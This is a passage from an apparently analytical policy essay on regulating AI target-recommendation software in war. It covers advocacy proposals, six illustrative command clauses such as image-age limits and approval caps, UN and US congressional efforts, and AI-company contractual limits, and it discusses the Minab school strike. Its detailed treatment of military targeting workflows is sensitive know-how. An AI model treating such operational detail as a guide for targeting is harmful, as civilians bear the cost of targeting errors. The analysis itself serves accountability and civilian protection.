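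One of Human Rights Watch's main arguments is that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system it does not understand well enough. The law requires people who plan attacks to anticipate the effects of what they use, but simulations and trials show only part of how a learning system behaves, and data from one war may be a poor test for another. The argument is convincing for weapons but too strong for recommendations, because staff can confirm from other evidence that a site is a fuel depot even if they know nothing about the software that suggested it. It does hold where the recommendation has replaced that check.

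The ICRC's advice is more limited. According to Hudson, it recommended in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General that operations be followed by reviews, and that AI systems be re-tested or suspended when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality. Scholars have made narrower proposals. Wolf wants forces to measure a system's error rate before relying on it, and Assaad and Dorsey want a new legal review whenever a system's function changes.

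### The case for a halt

In March 2026, Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, called on states to halt the use of AI-driven systems "as a basis for ..." until international rules are in place. Its paper, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), says those rules should keep such systems from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results. It also calls for a right for people to keep their personal data out of these systems.

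This halt would be wider than the moratorium that Human Rights Watch proposes. A headquarters could argue that Maven's ranking was never *the* basis for its decisions, because an officer approved each one, but it could hardly deny that software was *a* basis for the recommendations.

Guyot and Moyes argue that AI's imagined benefits for protecting civilians should not outweigh the harm people have actually suffered. They write that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. Their demand for evidence is fair, but the record from Gaza and Somalia is not enough to separate the effect of the software from that of looser rules. A halt to the software would also leave officers with the same old databases and fewer ways to catch errors in them. States could reduce this problem by halting only software that proposes or ranks targets, and keeping software that flags reasons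 to doubt targets people have already chosen.

The right to withhold data would be hard to apply to armies, since fighters could use it as easily as civilians and no intelligence service would honour it in wartime. It makes more sense as a right against companies that collect phone and social media data and might pass it on.

### Six possible clauses

Many of these demands are too general to put in an order. The clauses below reword them as orders a commander could issue. The numbers are illustrative.

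| Clause | What it would prevent | Cost in speed | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age limit:** nobody may strike a fixed target unless an analyst has compared its file with an image from the past 30 days | Strikes on buildings that have visibly changed use | About half an hour of an analyst's time per target | Whether commercial images showed the change |
| **Mandatory vetting:** a second analyst must confirm each target from a source the software did not use | Errors that begin in one record or one model | Hours for a planned target, and sometimes the loss of a moving one | Very little without access to files |
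| **Approval cap:** no officer may approve more than six targets an hour | Approval in seconds | More approvers, or fewer strikes | The average rate, if the force published the number of approvers |
| **Source and date:** every recommendation must show where each fact came from and when | Old records that look new, and one record that looks like three | Almost none | The design of the screen, but not whether anyone read it |
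| **Cumulative trigger:** when expected or confirmed civilian deaths in a campaign reach a set total, the commander must review it | Large totals built from small, separately approved harms | A review, perhaps with a pause | Confirmed deaths, but not forecasts |
| **Pause and audit:** credible evidence of grave civilian harm suspends the system in similar missions until an independent review ends | Repeats of the same error | Potentially days or weeks | Whether the force published a review |

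The age limit is the clause most likely to have saved the school at Minab. The satellite image that Amnesty examined was 89 days old on the day of the strike. The US instruction on collateral damage already required analysts to warn the commander when the newest image was more than 90 days old, and the clause would replace that warning with a prohibition. The limit has to apply to the comparison as well as the image, because a recent image doesn't help if nobody examines it. If all of the roughly 340 targets a day in Iran had been fixed sites, the comparisons would have taken 170 hours a day, or about 14 analysts working twelve-hour shifts.

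The important part of the mandatory vetting clause is the requirement to consult "a source the software did not use". Otherwise, the clause would only add another approval to a file that several people had already misread. The gain from an independent source can be large, as in the earlier example of a million people and one classifier. The clause would be hardest to apply to targets such as a launcher that may drive off in ten minutes, for which a commander could accept a second sensor in place of a second analyst.

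The approval cap would slow targeting less than it seems to. With a cap of six targets an hour, one officer could approve 72 in a twelve-hour shift, so a headquarters would need 14 officers to approve 1,000 targets a day and 70 to approve 5,000. A looser cap might have no effect, because at 20 an hour, ten officers could approve 2,400 targets a day, well above the reported pace on the first day in Iran. A cap is better than a minimum time for each target because it lets an officer spend one minute on an obvious case and twenty on a doubtful one. The cap would have to apply to individual targets, because otherwise a commander could approve a list of 50 buildings as a single decision.

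A requirement to show the source and date of each fact is the easiest clause to adopt, and both Human Rights Watch and Article 36 call for traceability. But officers can ignore this information, as they reportedly ignored the warnings before Minab. The requirement would work best combined with the age limit, so that the software blocks any target whose last comparison is too old.

The cumulative trigger has to include confirmed deaths as well as forecasts, because a school recorded as a naval building adds almost nothing to the forecast. The total is hard to set. If strikes average 0.8 expected civilian deaths, a force making 340 strikes a day would reach a trigger of 200 in less than a day. Commanders would probably call that unworkable and ask for a higher figure, but they would at least have to say in advance what total they would accept.

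Hudson proposes the pause and audit as a "civilian stop rule", an idea borrowed from software engineering. A software team may agree on an "error budget" for an online service. If failures exceed it, the team releases nothing new until it has found and fixed the problem. Hudson's rule would also require a public explanation of the system's part in the harm. The existing duty to cancel an unlawful attack does not cover the tool that helped choose the target.

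This clause could not have saved the children at Minab, who died on the first day of the war, but it might have protected people near other sites with old records during the five weeks that followed. The military's own damage assessment came early enough to trigger a pause. The effect on operations depends on how broadly a commander reads "similar missions". Suspending Maven altogether would have slowed most of the campaign, while suspending it only for fixed sites with old records would have affected an unknown share. The pause should also cover the database, because otherwise staff could keep choosing targets by hand from the same wrong entries.

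Because the stop rule takes effect when a force acknowledges civilian deaths, it also gives the force a reason to acknowledge fewer and an enemy a reason to invent some. Someone outside the chain of command would therefore have to decide what evidence is credible. The choice of judge would matter a great deal, because the US and Airwars counts of civilian deaths in Somalia differ widely.

Most of these clauses would need exceptions for emergencies, and US law already has a model for supervising such exceptions. The Pentagon may waive its approval process for autonomous weapons for urgent military need, but since the defence act for 2026 it must tell Congress within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system and the expected duration, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. A similar notice for every waived age limit would be too much during a war, but a monthly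 count would show whether exceptions had become routine.

If a military would accept only two of the six proposals, the age limit and the source-and-date clause seem the best choice. They address the best-documented error, take little time, and don't depend on proving that AI caused anything.

### Talks between governments

The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on AI in the military domain in December 2024 and December 2025, but such resolutions do not create binding rules for armies. The later one led to the informal June exchanges in Geneva, which were open to groups outside government. A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. Human Rights Watch objects that these and similar documents rely on abstract language about "responsibility", which may obscure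 duties that states already have. None of these documents sets a rule as specific as a maximum age for target data.

The talks on autonomous weapons have gone further, but they don't deal with decision support. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons and which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General Guterres urged its review conference in November 2026 to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations.

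The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Support is much broader in the General Assembly, where states vote. One resolution there had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

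An agreement on those terms would probably not cover decision support. The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, and both Human Rights Watch and Article 36 treat targeting software as a separate problem that needs its own rules. Negotiators could still include borderline cases, such as a system that fires unless somebody objects, but the agreement would not cover a program that ranks 400 buildings for an officer to approve.

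### Bills and hearings in Congress

The US Congress has come closer than the UN to regulating AI recommendations, through the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. According to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the Pentagon would have to update its policies for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes language that names target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations. The updated policies would have to cover testing, human involvement, auditability and the rapid re-checking of systems. Another section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents.

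The House text would close the gap in Directive 3000.09 for software such as Maven, but the committee's summary lists subjects the policy must address and leaves the standards to the Pentagon. The department could comply with a paragraph on "human involvement" that allowed 45 seconds for each target. The text gives the Pentagon a year to comply. It also calls for procedures to identify which commanders authorise, supervise and can stop a use of force, which would make it easier to trace responsibility.

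The Senate version is more detailed and sets a firmer minimum standard, according to Basumallik and colleagues, though it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not directly address waivers. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026, so its provisions could still change.

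Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the use of AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved. One answer, which Basumallik and colleagues suggest, is to let detailed rules expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them. But a rule could then lapse in the middle of a war because nobody had time to debate it.

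Oversight also depends on what members know. During the war with Iran, the committee's leaders said they lacked a clear picture of how the military was using AI. Its chairman, Mike Rogers, said, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026) would require the Pentagon to report within 60 days on its use of AI in the Iran strikes between February 28 and June 10. Such a report could show what Maven recommended in the Minab case, which has been hard to judge without that information.

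The 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, and it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a targeting tool built for one special operations unit might not.

The September 2026 hearing, at which witnesses doubted that human approval ensures control, appears to be the one that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a House body that can hold hearings but cannot write or amend bills. Its five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutions and a Ukrainian-led governance institute, and none represented the Pentagon. The hearing put their criticisms on record without testing them against accounts from the people who run the systems. *Questions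 for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has since proposed questions for members to ask defence officials.

### Limits set by AI companies

A company that sells AI to a military can restrict its use by contract, in effect adding a rule that no commander wrote. The best-known case, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, did little to limit target recommendations. A person still approved the strikes in Iran, so the company's objection to autonomous weapons apparently did not cover Claude's role in ranking targets there.

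The dispute also showed how little control a supplier has. NOTUS reported that the military kept using Claude to plan strikes in Iran after officials announced a ban on the company. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to make sure it can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. A company that refuses a use can therefore expect to lose the contract to a competitor.

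Some reasonably object to letting companies decide such things at all, because voters cannot remove a supplier as they can a government that sets bad rules of engagement, and because a contractual ban could block a lawful and necessary attack. Human Rights Watch replies that, under UN principles, companies are themselves responsible for avoiding contributing to human rights abuses and should take extra care in war. Both points can be right, because a company can have a duty to refuse some work without having authority over how an army fights.

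Suppliers might do more good by improving the product than by banning its use. A contract could require the software to meet the source-and-date clause, group facts that come from the same source, and keep a log that investigators can read. These requirements would leave decisions with commanders, and a company could meet them without knowing anything about a secret operation.
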